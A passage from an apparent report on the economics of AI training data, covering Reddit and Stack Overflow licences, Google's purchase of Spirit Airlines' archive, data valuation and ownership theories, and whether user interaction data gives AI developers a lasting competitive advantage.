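
AI developers buy interaction data mainly by licensing posts from public forums and purchasing companies' internal archives, often after the companies have closed. Known prices range from a single payment of $10 million for the emails, chats and business records of Spirit Airlines to roughly $60 million a year for Reddit's posts. These prices are a poor guide to the data's value, because the same records can be worth a lot to one developer and almost nothing to another. In both markets, developers pay whoever controls the records, and the people who wrote them usually get nothing.

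### Forum licences

Reddit, a site with thousands of topic-based discussion forums, has the best-known licences. Google reportedly pays it about $60 million a year, a figure the marketing news site PPC Land cites as a benchmark for conversational text. In the filing for its 2024 stock-market listing, Reddit said the data licences it had signed that January were worth $203 million in total over two to three years. OpenAI signed a licence with Reddit in May 2024, but neither company published the price.

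Google and OpenAI get Reddit's archive and a feed of new posts, structured so that a developer can tell which comment replies to which. Reddit's filing listed more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments, so $60 million for a year's access is about 0.35 cents per item. Reddit apparently thinks this is too little. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company wanted to be paid more under future contracts as its posts became more important to AI answers.

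Stack Overflow also signed deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024, without disclosing the sums. Some users protested the OpenAI deal by trying to delete or deface their best answers. Moderators restored the text and suspended several of those users. Stack Overflow has much less new material to sell than Reddit because few programmers still post questions there. An AI company that licenses its data gets mostly old posts, many of which it may already have scraped.

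Developers have no reason to buy a licence if they can take the same text for free, so Reddit has gone to court to stop unlicensed use. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company's crawlers had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping firms, alleging that they had collected Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

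Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts but give the company a broad licence to use them. The company's suit against Anthropic therefore relied on claims such as breach of Reddit's user agreement. Users haven't received a share of the licence fees, because they had already given Reddit the rights it needed to sell access.

### Why developers buy company archives

There is also a newer market for companies' internal records. SimpleClosure, a start-up that winds down failed businesses, opened a marketplace for them, Asset Hub, in April 2026. It had reported more than 150 deals by October, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and court filings. Some buyers are intermediaries, such as Micro1, which trains its own models on data it buys and also sells data to the large AI developers.

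These archives are small as a source of text. Spirit's contains about 600 million emails and chats, or 30 billion tokens if the average message has 50. That is 0.2% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Archives are more useful for building practice environments, which are copies of a workplace where an AI agent can attempt a task and get a score.

Software is the clearest example of this. Spirit's archive includes 516 code repositories with 372,585 recorded changes, along with reviewers' comments, bug reports and test results. An AI developer can give an agent a real task in a realistic setting by restoring the code to its state just before a programmer fixed a bug and providing the bug report. The developer can then check the agent's solution by running the tests.

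Office work is harder to reconstruct. If a plane breaks down in Orlando, a mechanic may log the fault in one system while managers discuss it in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat app, and a scheduler reassigns the crew in another. A developer could give an AI agent the messages and records available at 9 a.m. and ask it to find a new crew. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* suggests that Google could use the links between Spirit's records in roughly this way, to train or test tools that work across several systems. Google hasn't named a product or model.

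The environment also needs a way to score the agent's plan. It could compare the plan with what Spirit's staff did, but if the staff chose poorly, an agent with a better plan would lose points. Finished documents have the same weakness, but an archive at least shows some of the steps and what happened next.

### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit, an American budget airline already in bankruptcy, stopped flying on 2 May 2026, and about 17,000 people lost their jobs. Its administrators sold what they could, including its records, to repay creditors. Bidding for the records opened at $5 million on 14 August, according to TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines*. Google won with $10 million, and Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, became the backup bidder at $7.5 million. ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit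 Airlines data* mentions a third bidder without naming it.

PPC Land reports that the assets listed in the court filing include 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million Teams records, about 38 million stored documents, 667,563 requests for IT help, and millions of fare, flight and maintenance records. They also include payroll records and files on 175,658 employees, some dating from 1986.

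The list leaves out passenger profiles, loyalty accounts, recorded customer calls and customer-service chats. The airline could still sell other hospitality or travel companies a list of its customers and what each spent per year.

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, a trade union, objected that these protections were designed for consumers rather than employees. In a court filing quoted in Hong's *‘Adding insult to injury’* (2026), it described the deal's privacy design as "consumer-facing" and its contents as "disproportionately employee-facing". The contract required a contractor to de-identify the records before Google received them, but defined de-identification as removing links to a "consumer". According to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, the union also argued that a disciplinary letter or a request for medical leave remains sensitive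 even without a name.

The union wanted confidentiality for the staff, but did not try to stop the sale or claim a share of the money. Google said it had no interest in personal information and would receive none.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a brief supporting the union on 1 October. The court's privacy ombudsman then recommended approval, but had reviewed only the protections for customers. A week after EPIC's brief, 121 members of Congress also took up the union's case in a letter to Google and Spirit. The letter, published by the Office of Representative Hoyle (2026), asked the companies to exclude payroll, training and time records, and any emails and chats containing information about flight attendants.

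Google agreed in November to new terms for buying Spirit Airlines' data. The sale now excludes medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll data and grievance filings (Vasile, *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data*, 2026). It also excludes safety and disciplinary records and identification documents (Smalley, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, 2026). Google must process the data in a secure environment and may not try to identify anyone in it (Shepardson, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*, 2026).

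The contractor must assess the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees from the de-identified records. An independent reviewer, chosen in consultation with the unions, must then examine that assessment before the contractor can certify the data. The August contract gave staff no such outside check, since the contractor only had to satisfy Google.

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. The union had agreed to withdraw its objection as long as the final order kept its protections. The staff got the most sensitive files removed, but Google still gets millions of their everyday emails and Teams chats, which the members of Congress had also wanted removed.

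### What Google paid per message

The list of assets gives 600 million emails and Teams records, so Google's bid comes to about 1.7 cents each:

| Offer | Amount | Per message |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid | $5 million | 0.8 cents |
| Mercor's backup bid | $7.5 million | 1.3 cents |
| Google's winning bid | $10 million | 1.7 cents |
| Micro1's offer after the auction | $12.5 million | 2.1 cents |

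Micro1 made the highest offer, but only after the deadline. It promised to leave out sensitive employment material and to destroy the raw records after processing them, which covered some of the protections the union was asking for. Google kept the deal because the auction had closed.

The 1.7-cent figure is rough. It assigns the whole price to the messages, although Google was also buying software, documents and flight data. The counts are round numbers, and a Teams "record" may not always be a message. But the November exclusions reduced what Google will receive without reducing the price, and under the August contract Google also pays for de-identification. The number of messages that will remain and the cost of processing them are not public.

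Neon, the app that bought recordings of phone calls, offered its users 30 cents a minute. Google got about 18 Spirit messages for the same amount. Clear recordings of speech may be harder to find than office emails, but the bigger reason for the price difference is probably that Neon had to persuade each caller to take part, while Google only had to deal with a bankrupt company and its creditors.

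### Why nobody knows the right price

The cost of producing an ordinary good sets a rough minimum for its price. The chief executive of The New York Times has put the cost of its journalism at close to $2 billion a year, and PPC Land reports that the newspaper uses this figure as a starting point for licensing talks. Spirit's emails are a by-product of running an airline and cost nothing extra to produce, so for a seller that is closing down, almost any payment is better than none.

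Data is also nonrival, meaning that one developer's use of it doesn't stop others from using it. A reseller could therefore pay more than any single developer would. Trent Krupp, commenting on the auction on X, thought the archive might be worth three to five times Google's price and that Mercor should have outbid Google and sold copies to several AI developers. His estimate is a guess, but the reasoning is sound. If four developers would each pay $5 million for a copy, the archive is worth $20 million to a reseller.

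The August contract allowed the buyer to pass the de-identified data on to others who accepted the same restrictions. It barred Spirit from selling the archive to anyone else, so Google was also paying for control over who else got it. That control may be worth more to a large developer than the text itself.

Buyers also have trouble judging data before they own it. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until they have it, but by then they have got it without paying. A seller can offer a sample or let the buyer inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement, and Google signed such an agreement with Spirit in June. But a sample may not reveal that a key database is half empty or that de-identification has broken the links between systems. Spirit sold its records "as is", with no promise that they were accurate or complete.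 A cautious buyer would bid less to allow for that risk.

The last source of uncertainty is the marginal value of data, which is how much a model improves when a developer adds a given amount to its existing data. An agent that has never dealt with a cancelled flight may learn a lot from an airline's emails, but one already trained on the records of five other airlines would learn much less. Two developers could therefore reasonably make very different bids for the same archive.

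### Dividing the value between contributors

The Shapley value is economists' standard way to divide a joint gain among contributors whose value depends on one another. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add to the gain, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied this method to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019), where the gain is the improvement in a model's performance.

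Suppose two airlines sell similar archives. Either archive alone would improve a developer's agent by $6 million worth, but both together would improve it by only $7 million worth because they overlap so much.

| Order of purchase | Added by airline A | Added by airline B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $6 million | $1 million |
| B, then A | $1 million | $6 million |
| Average | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

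Each airline's Shapley value is therefore $3.5 million. The method also works when data sources are worth more together than separately. If a set of emails is worth $2 million alone, the matching flight records $1 million alone, and the linked set $9 million, the method assigns $5 million to the emails and $4 million to the flight records. The extra value from linking is one reason buyers want de-identification to preserve links, for example by giving a mechanic the same code name in every system.

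Shapley values are fair in the sense that identical contributions earn identical shares and the shares add up to the total. But they are not market prices. A developer that already has airline A's archive gains only $1 million from adding airline B's, so it won't pay B's Shapley value of $3.5 million.

They are also hard to calculate. An exact calculation requires the value of every possible combination of contributors. With 20 contributors there are more than a million combinations, and in principle the developer would have to train a model on each. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling orders at random and taking shortcuts in training, but the developer of a chatbot with a hundred million users would still have to group users.

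Contributors can also game the formula by submitting duplicates. Suppose airline A submits an exact copy of its archive under another name. With three contributors, B adds $6 million in the third of the orders where it comes first, and $1 million in the rest. B's value falls to about $2.7 million, and A's two entries collect about $4.3 million, although the copy is useless to the developer. A payment scheme for chat users would give people the same reason to open extra accounts and send the same prompts from each.

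Finally, the result depends on how the developer measures improvement. If Meta paid people according to how many more hearts its chatbot received because of their chats, it would pay the most for data that helped the chatbot win hearts, including by saying goodbye nicely. This would divide the money fairly according to the data's value to Meta, but not its value to users.

### Data as labour

The case for paying people for their data goes beyond fairness. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff and colleagues, says that technology companies mostly treat data as capital, a by-product of people's activity that a company can collect and own. The paper proposes treating it instead as labour, something people produce and should be able to charge for.

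They argue that free data is often poor, since people who aren't paid have little reason to explain what was wrong with an answer. The rarity of explicit feedback fits this argument. They add that payment could give people an income from systems that may replace some of their work, and they expect individuals to need something like a union to bargain for them, because a few large platforms buy most of the data.

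One objection to paying the people who produce the data is that each would receive very little. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the end of 2023, so if it had passed on all of Google's $60 million a year, each would have received about 82 cents a year. If Google's $10 million had gone to the 17,000 people who lost their jobs at Spirit, each would have received about $590, which would be useful but wouldn't replace a wage.

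Equal shares, however, ignore large differences in what people contribute. A mechanic who wrote hundreds of careful explanations of engine faults may have contributed far more than a colleague who mostly answered "thanks". Developers already pay experts well to write examples, so they may be willing to pay for the most useful part of a log. For everyone else, the terms of use may matter more than the money. The Spirit union, for example, bargained collectively, as the 2018 paper recommends, and won confidentiality.

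### Who should own the data

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti start *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) from the premise that many companies can use the same data at once. If that data can improve their products, society loses when a single company keeps it to itself. In their model, a company's output is D^η × L, where D is the data it uses, L is its labour, and η measures how much data matters.

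If ten companies with equal amounts of data share all of it, D rises tenfold for each company and its output rises by a factor of 10^η. If η is 0.06, for example, each company produces about 15% more with the same staff. Ten factories sharing a machine would not get this gain, because only one could use it at a time.

Companies that own the data may still refuse to share it, because a rival could use it to replace them. Jones and Tonetti find that it can work much better for consumers to own the data. Consumers don't care which company wins, so they can sell the same data to all of them while holding back what they want to keep private. In the model, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. A ban on selling data does badly because it blocks useful sharing as well as harmful sharing.

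The proposal to give "the user" ownership fits an individual's driving records better than office email. An email thread about a late flight has several participants, who may be discussing someone outside the thread, and their employer normally owns the account. The proposal doesn't settle which of these parties can sell the thread.

*Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues, shows that the price everyone can get for their data falls even if every record has one clear owner, because one person's data often reveals something about others.

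Suppose two colleagues each value keeping their working lives private at $100, and either one's messages reveal 90% of what there is to know about the other. Once one has sold their messages, the other has only $10 worth of privacy left to protect and will sell for $10. Each expects the other to sell, so both accept $10. The buyer pays $20 in total, and the colleagues lose privacy they valued at $200. If the data is worth $60 to the buyer, the sale goes ahead even though it leaves the three of them $140 worse off overall.

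Low prices therefore don't prove that people are indifferent to their privacy. Acemoglu et al. also show that competition between buyers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because colleagues' messages reveal just as much about a person when there is a second buyer.

The two papers differ on how far to rely on individual ownership of data. In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers weigh their own privacy against the payment, which works if the harm from a sale falls mainly on the seller. With work messages, much of the harm often falls on other people, so the second paper's warning seems more relevant. A flight attendant who withheld her own emails would still appear in her colleagues' emails. A union can bargain for her and her colleagues together, but it doesn't represent the passengers and suppliers who also appear in the messages.

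### Whether users are already paid

The usual reply to proposals like these is that users already get free or better service in return for their data. For some services, this benefit is large. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans to choose between keeping online services and receiving money, and estimated that the typical person would want about $17,500 a year to give up search engines, far more than any plausible payment for search logs. WildChat's users also got free access to GPT-4 in return for their data.

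But the free service often doesn't depend on sharing data. A ChatGPT user who opts out of training can still use ChatGPT for free, so users who stay in get almost nothing extra for their data. Subscribers who share their chats have already paid for the service.

Better service comes closer to being payment for data, because training on users' reactions has improved some products, such as Tencent's coding assistant. But people who refuse to share their data get the improved product too, so the improvement is a benefit to users in general rather than a payment to those who supplied the data. That benefit may well justify collecting it.

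The reply applies poorly to employees. Spirit's staff used email and Teams because their jobs required it, and Google gave them no free product in return. Their employer can answer that it paid them wages for everything they wrote at work, and that the resulting records belonged to the company, like a finished repair or a cleaned cabin.

That answer is partly persuasive, since most employees don't expect a royalty on their emails. But Spirit's staff agreed to their wages before anyone was buying airline emails to train AI agents, so those wages probably didn't include anything for that use. Agents trained on the archive may also compete with office workers for jobs. In August, Spirit still owed its flight attendants holiday and sick pay.

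Google's $10 million goes first to the lenders who financed the bankruptcy, according to Novaknown, and the three most senior executives stood to receive payments tied to the proceeds of the asset sales. Staff whose unpaid wages exceed a legal limit rank behind the lenders for the excess and may recover little of it.

Employees at a company that is still operating have a better chance to negotiate, because they can agree on terms before they write the messages. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said after the settlement that the union would seek contractual protections from all its employers, as well as new federal and state laws.

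## Whether interaction data gives a lasting competitive advantage

Premise 5 is that rivals can neither obtain the same interaction logs nor replace them. Rivals mostly can't obtain them, because the best logs record private reactions to one company's own product. The claim that they can't replace them is much weaker. In web search, a huge supply of clicks has helped to protect Google, mainly by improving its answers to rare queries. But AI developers with far fewer users than OpenAI have built models as good as OpenAI's or close to it. User data probably explains some of a leading developer's position, but not most of it.

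### The data feedback loop

In a data feedback loop, more users give a company more data, the data improves the product, and the better product draws more users. In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright list seven reasons why this loop may not protect a leader for long. Most of them can be summarised as three conditions.

The first condition is that the data must be exclusive. VAAK, a Japanese start-up, used 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video to train software that spots shoplifters, but competitors could get similar video fairly easily. Owning a lot of data also isn't enough if it's the wrong kind. The founder of x.ai, which made an AI agent that arranged meetings by email, said in 2015 that Google had no useful data for this despite running Gmail and Google Calendar. Nobody had yet recorded how people reply when an agent proposes a time. Chatbot logs meet the exclusivity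 condition well, because only the company that runs the chatbot sees how people react to it.

The second condition is that more data must keep improving the product in ways customers care about. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first maker of such thermostats, soon had serious competitors. A smart television may collect years of viewing data, but most buyers care more about picture quality than recommendations.

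The third is that the improvement has to benefit the company before rivals catch up. If rivals can see a new feature, they can copy it without the data behind it. They may also have more to gain from future data than the leader. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models a product's value to a customer as s + f(N), where s is its value without any customer data, N is the number of past customers, and f(N) is how much the company has learned from them, which eventually levels off.

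Suppose an established assistant is worth $10 a month to each customer and has stopped improving. A new one is worth only $8, but a year of customer data would raise that to $12. Both cost the same to run. Even if the established company cuts its price to cost, the newcomer can compete by charging $2 a month less than cost for a year. It can then charge $2 more than cost, recovering its losses in the second year and making a profit from the third. The newcomer needs investors who will fund a year of losses and who believe the data will bring the improvement. With their backing, it can compete despite the established company's larger stock of data.

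### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

Hagiu and Wright distinguish two ways of learning from customers. In across-user learning, one person's data improves the product for others, as when Google Maps uses drivers' phones to detect a traffic jam. In within-user learning, the data improves it only for that person, as when a thermostat learns its owner's preferences.

Within-user learning makes it harder for users to switch chatbots. Someone who has spent a year telling a chatbot about their allergies, their colleagues and how they like letters written would have to tell a rival chatbot all of it again. But this gives the company no advantage with a new customer, who would have to tell either chatbot everything for the first time.

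Learning about each user and learning across users protect a company best together. If I expect to stay with a search engine because it has adapted to my habits, I have a reason to choose the one I think other people will use, since their searches will improve my results later. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this, even though users can easily switch to Bing. The two kinds of learning can also reinforce each other. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found that having more data on each user made learning across users more efficient in Yahoo's search data.

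AI developers can use both across-user learning, such as training a model on everyone's corrections, and within-user learning, such as a chatbot's memory of one person. Cursor is also exploring versions of its coding agent, Composer, for particular organisations, according to Jackson and colleagues. A company whose programmers had used such a version for two years would lose more by leaving Cursor than one that had used the standard model.

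### How quickly the returns diminish

A leader's advantage also depends on how much additional logs would improve its models. In many machine-learning tasks, error falls as a small power of the amount of data. Suppose, for example, that error is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of logs. Doubling the number of logs would then cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as many logs.

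The same formula shows how far behind a smaller rival would be if everything else were equal:

| Rival's data compared with the leader's | Rival's error compared with the leader's |
|---|---|
| Half | 7% higher |
| A tenth | 26% higher |
| A hundredth | 58% higher |
| A thousandth | About twice as high |

Whether 26% more error matters depends on the task. If the leader's assistant gets 5 requests in 100 wrong, the rival's gets about 6.3 wrong, and many users wouldn't notice. They might notice if the mistakes were serious. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy takes far more data than reaching 90%, but is worth much more because lives depend on it.

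In the formula, old logs are as useful as new ones. If a log loses its value after a month, only the last month's data counts. A leader would then have to retain its users to stay ahead, because ten years of records would give it no advantage over a rival with as many users today.

The argument for a lasting advantage also assumes that a company trains on everything it collects, but the main training set for Tencent's coding assistant was only about 2% as large as one day's requests. A rival with a hundredth of the users would receive that many requests in about two days, though it would need longer to find as many good ones.

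### What clicks do for search results

Web search is the best-studied case of a data feedback loop, because search engines have recorded for decades which results people click. The effect of this data is hard to isolate, since popular queries may get better results simply because they are easier to answer. For example, a search engine needs little data from earlier clicks to answer a search for "facebook".

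He, Kannan and colleagues, in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, tried to avoid this problem by following the same queries over time. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which owns Bing and has an interest in the answer. They used the logs of two large search engines and picked about 18,000 queries that were rare at first and then became fairly popular, with 1,000 to 2,000 clicks in a year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, which reflects how often people clicked on a result.

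Over the first 1,000 clicks, the rate rose about two percentage points, from 67% at one search engine and 71% at the other. New web pages didn't explain the rise, since about 98% of clicks went to pages already in the search engine's index. The researchers had found a difference of around 20 points when they simply compared popular queries with rare ones, so most of that difference probably came from the queries themselves.

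Two percentage points may still matter commercially. He et al. imagine a new search engine that reaches 60% with no click history while established ones are at 70%. Two or three points would then be 20–30% of the gap.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled test with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries using different amounts of its click data, from 100% down to 0.1%, without changing its algorithm. For 493 of the queries, about 590 people rated results from Cliqz, Google and Bing without knowing which search engine had produced them.

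For popular queries, Cliqz did about as well with 20% of its data as with all of it, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were still improving when it used all its data, and they were clearly worse than Google's. These were queries that people in the sample made about once a week, but together they made up 74% of all searches. A new search engine could therefore match Google on the most common queries and still give people worse results most days.

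The size of the effect on rare queries is uncertain. To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved each link's click count and rounded down, so every link with a single click disappeared. Deleting half the clicks at random would have kept about half of those links, so the rounding probably exaggerates the benefit of extra data for rare queries. But Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller dataset, and retraining would probably have made its results worse still. Klein and colleagues also couldn't test whether Cliqz would catch up with Google if it had Google's data.

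An experiment in China had a similar result under more realistic conditions. A smaller search engine had been using data from the market leader, and researchers cut off that data for some of its users. Klein and colleagues report that the click-through rate on search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

These results may not carry over fully to chatbots. A traditional search engine relies on earlier clicks partly because it has trouble working out what an unusual query means. He et al. found that 1.1 billion rare queries expressed only about a tenth as many different intentions, so an algorithm that recognises paraphrases needs fewer clicks per query. A language model has learned to recognise paraphrases from ordinary text. However, it can't learn from old text which of two new restaurants people prefer, so clicks would still help with that.

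### The Google case

In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google had signed exclusive contracts that paid phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to make it the default search engine. These contracts covered about half of all American queries, and Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021.

The data feedback loop was central to the ruling. The contracts denied rivals queries, and therefore the data they needed to improve. Judge Mehta (2025) notes in *United States v. Google LLC* that people entered nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Bing therefore could not learn from most of the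 rare queries that mattered so much in the Cliqz experiment.

But the case doesn't show how much of Google's success came from data. Google already had 80% of the market in 2009, before the period of illegal conduct, and reached 89% by 2020. Mehta found that Google's better search results, steady innovation and brand had also played an important part, and that Microsoft had been slow to respond to smartphones. He declined to work out what share of Google's data advantage came from the illegal contracts, because the law didn't require it.

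As part of its remedy, the court ordered Google in September 2025 to give "qualified competitors" parts of its search index (the database of web pages it searches) and some records of how users interact with results. Google doesn't have to share its advertising data. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v. Google search case*, Google must supply the data at marginal cost, the extra cost of providing it.

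AI developers can also qualify to receive Google's data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment in December, names OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that should have no trouble renewing their status each year. Qualifying companies may use the data to improve a search engine, search advertising or a chatbot that answers questions on a wide range of topics. They may not sell it or pass it on without permission, partly because it may still contain sensitive information about users. The judgment lasts six years. It binds only Google, so OpenAI doesn't have to share its own logs.

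Economists disagree about whether such sharing helps consumers in the long run. Prüfer and Schottmüller, whose model Klein and colleagues describe, expect one company to end up dominating a market like search, and then nobody to invest much in improving the product. A small rival won't spend heavily on a better search engine if the leader can use its own data to copy the improvement cheaply. Sharing the data could restore the incentive to invest. Hagiu and Wright agree that consumers generally gain when the weaker company learns more. But companies that expect to have to share their data later have less reason to attract customers now with low prices or free products.

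Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other partners (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October Google asked the court to throw out the finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the lower court over how to carry out the remedies, and Google says the government's demands go beyond the order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

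The European Union also requires companies to share search data. Article 6(11) of its Digital Markets Act, which the EU has enforced since March 2024, lets other providers of online search engines request data on users' queries from a "gatekeeper", the Act's term for a very large platform. Klein and colleagues think their results support this rule, though they doubt that sharing alone would create real competition. A chatbot developer's claim to the data depends on whether its product counts as a search engine. The American order is clearer because it covers chatbots by name. Like that order, Article 6(11) concerns search data, so it doesn't on its face give anyone a right to another company's chatbot conversations.

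### Cursor and SpaceX

Cursor has one of the best cases among AI developers for a lasting data advantage. It uses programmers' reactions to retrain its Composer model every few hours, and a smaller rival would find it hard to match two features of this process.

People's reactions are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say the method needs large batches of data before the model makes progress. A rival with a tenth of Cursor's users would need about ten times as long to collect the same batch. Cursor's logs also record Composer's mistakes, so a rival that obtained them would find them less useful for its own model.

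The second feature also limits how long the advantage lasts. If last month's reactions to an older version of Composer are less useful even to Cursor, its stored logs lose value quickly. Its advantage then comes from a steady supply of fresh data, which would shrink if programmers moved to another product.

In April 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, The Batch). It signed a binding agreement in June (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026) and completed the purchase on 14 August, paying entirely in shares (Nordqvist, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, 2026).

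The $60 billion price for Cursor doesn't show what its interaction data is worth alone, because SpaceX also got Cursor's customers, engineers, software and income. *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (Bonifacic, 2026) gives the purpose as strengthening xAI, which could refer to the data or any of these other assets.

Cursor's own comments on its acquisition by SpaceX were about computing power. It said the deal would give it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run (Sunil, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*, 2026). The $60 billion price also gave its owners a reason to sell. Still, a company with one of the fastest data feedback loops in the industry evidently thought it needed much more than data to compete with the largest developers.

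Composer's test results fit this view. According to The Batch, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 65, both at high settings. Its main advantage was price, at $0.44 per task in its faster mode compared with $4.14 for Claude at its maximum setting. User data may have helped Cursor decide what to improve, but a cheap specialised model can also win customers without such data.

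### What rivals can use instead

Distillation is the most direct substitute for a leader's logs. A rival that trains on the answers of the leader's model gets some of the benefit of the ratings and corrections that shaped those answers, without seeing that data. The leader can forbid this in its terms of use, but it can't hide the answers from paying customers.

In Liu, Zhang and Choi's experiment, copying a stronger model accounted for over four-fifths of Mistral-7B's gain on short questions, and users' complaints accounted for the rest. But Mistral-7B was a weak model, so this result may not apply to a rival that has nearly caught up with the leader.

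Distillation also depends on having a better model to copy. Qwen3-4B, for example, got much worse when it was trained to copy the chatbot replies in WildChat. A company that relies on copying can stay close to the leader but will find it hard to overtake it.

Rivals can also start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Open models help newcomers without users or the money to train a large model from scratch. But they can also make user data more valuable, because if every maker of coding tools can download the same strong model, the companies with the best records of programmers' reactions have one of the few remaining ways to improve on it.

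Simulated tasks like Cursor's can also replace some logs, since a rival could create similar tasks from public code. They are a poorer substitute for logs that show what a busy programmer means by a vague request.

Finally, developers can buy data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2025 paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that a lack of data doesn't currently keep newcomers out of generative AI, because they can get it from open collections or commercial sellers. This is persuasive for text and the general skills that models learn from it, but less so for users' reactions to a company's own latest model, which nobody else can sell.

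A leading developer also can't train on everything its customers send, because contracts with businesses usually exclude training by default. If it has many large corporate customers, it may have much less usable data than its traffic suggests. It can still learn from these customers' messages in other ways. *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) points out that OpenAI sorted 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations by task and job title and compared them with the organisations' financial results. Chavez co-founded a company that sells privacy software, so he has an interest in the subject, but his example is a good one. A developer could use such an analysis to decide which product to build next without training a model on the messages.

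### How much of a leader's position user data explains

If user data decided who had the best model, the company with the most users should have stayed well ahead. Figures from the Google case allow a rough test. OpenAI calculated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market, Gemini 7% and Claude 3%. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI over 200 million, Gemini 140 million and China's DeepSeek 50 million.

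ChatGPT therefore had about 28 times Claude's share. By the earlier formula, a gap that size would leave Claude with about 40% more error if nothing else differed. Yet by 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the coding index.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Shares of the chatbot market don't measure how many programmers use each model, so Anthropic may have had far more coding data than its 3% suggests. Coding tests also don't measure how pleasant a chatbot is to talk to, which ordinary users' reactions might do the most to improve. Even so, having 28 times as many users as Anthropic didn't give OpenAI a lasting lead in coding, one of the most valuable uses of AI.

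Other inputs explain more of a developer's competitive advantage than interaction data does. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) names computing power, talent and data as the key inputs for large AI models. Cursor's experience supports this view, since most of Composer's ability came from its base model and simulated tasks. Tencent's larger gain from users' reactions suggests that user data can matter more in a narrow product, where a company can collect many reactions to the same kind of task.

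The chatbot market has also been much more open than search. Mehta described it as highly competitive, with many new companies and plenty of capital, whereas no serious rival had entered general search for over a decade. Both markets produce huge amounts of interaction data, so the data can't be the only reason for the difference. Google's contracts and the newness of the chatbot market are part of the reason. Chatbots have been a mass product only since late 2022, and their data feedback loops may become stronger as more developers learn to retrain on user reactions every few hours.

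Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that market power in AI increasingly comes from controlling how new data is created and who can use it, and less from owning a large stock of it. This fits the evidence on Cursor, whose logs go out of date quickly, and on Google, which paid billions to keep new queries coming in. An AI developer could protect a data feedback loop in the same way by making its assistant the default on phones or in office software. Mehta's order already limits this strategy for Google, which may still pay phone makers to install its Gemini app but may not require them to leave out a rival's.

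## What interaction data reveals, and how privacy can be protected

A developer's interaction logs are private, which makes them hard for rivals to get but also means that collecting them can harm people. A chatbot user may describe an illness, a colleague's debts or an unpublished idea that they would never put on a web page. Developers can reduce this risk considerably, and they lose little by doing so when they only want to learn common patterns, such as how people ask for a shorter text. Rare records are much harder to protect without losing what makes them useful, and they are the records most needed to prevent model collapse.

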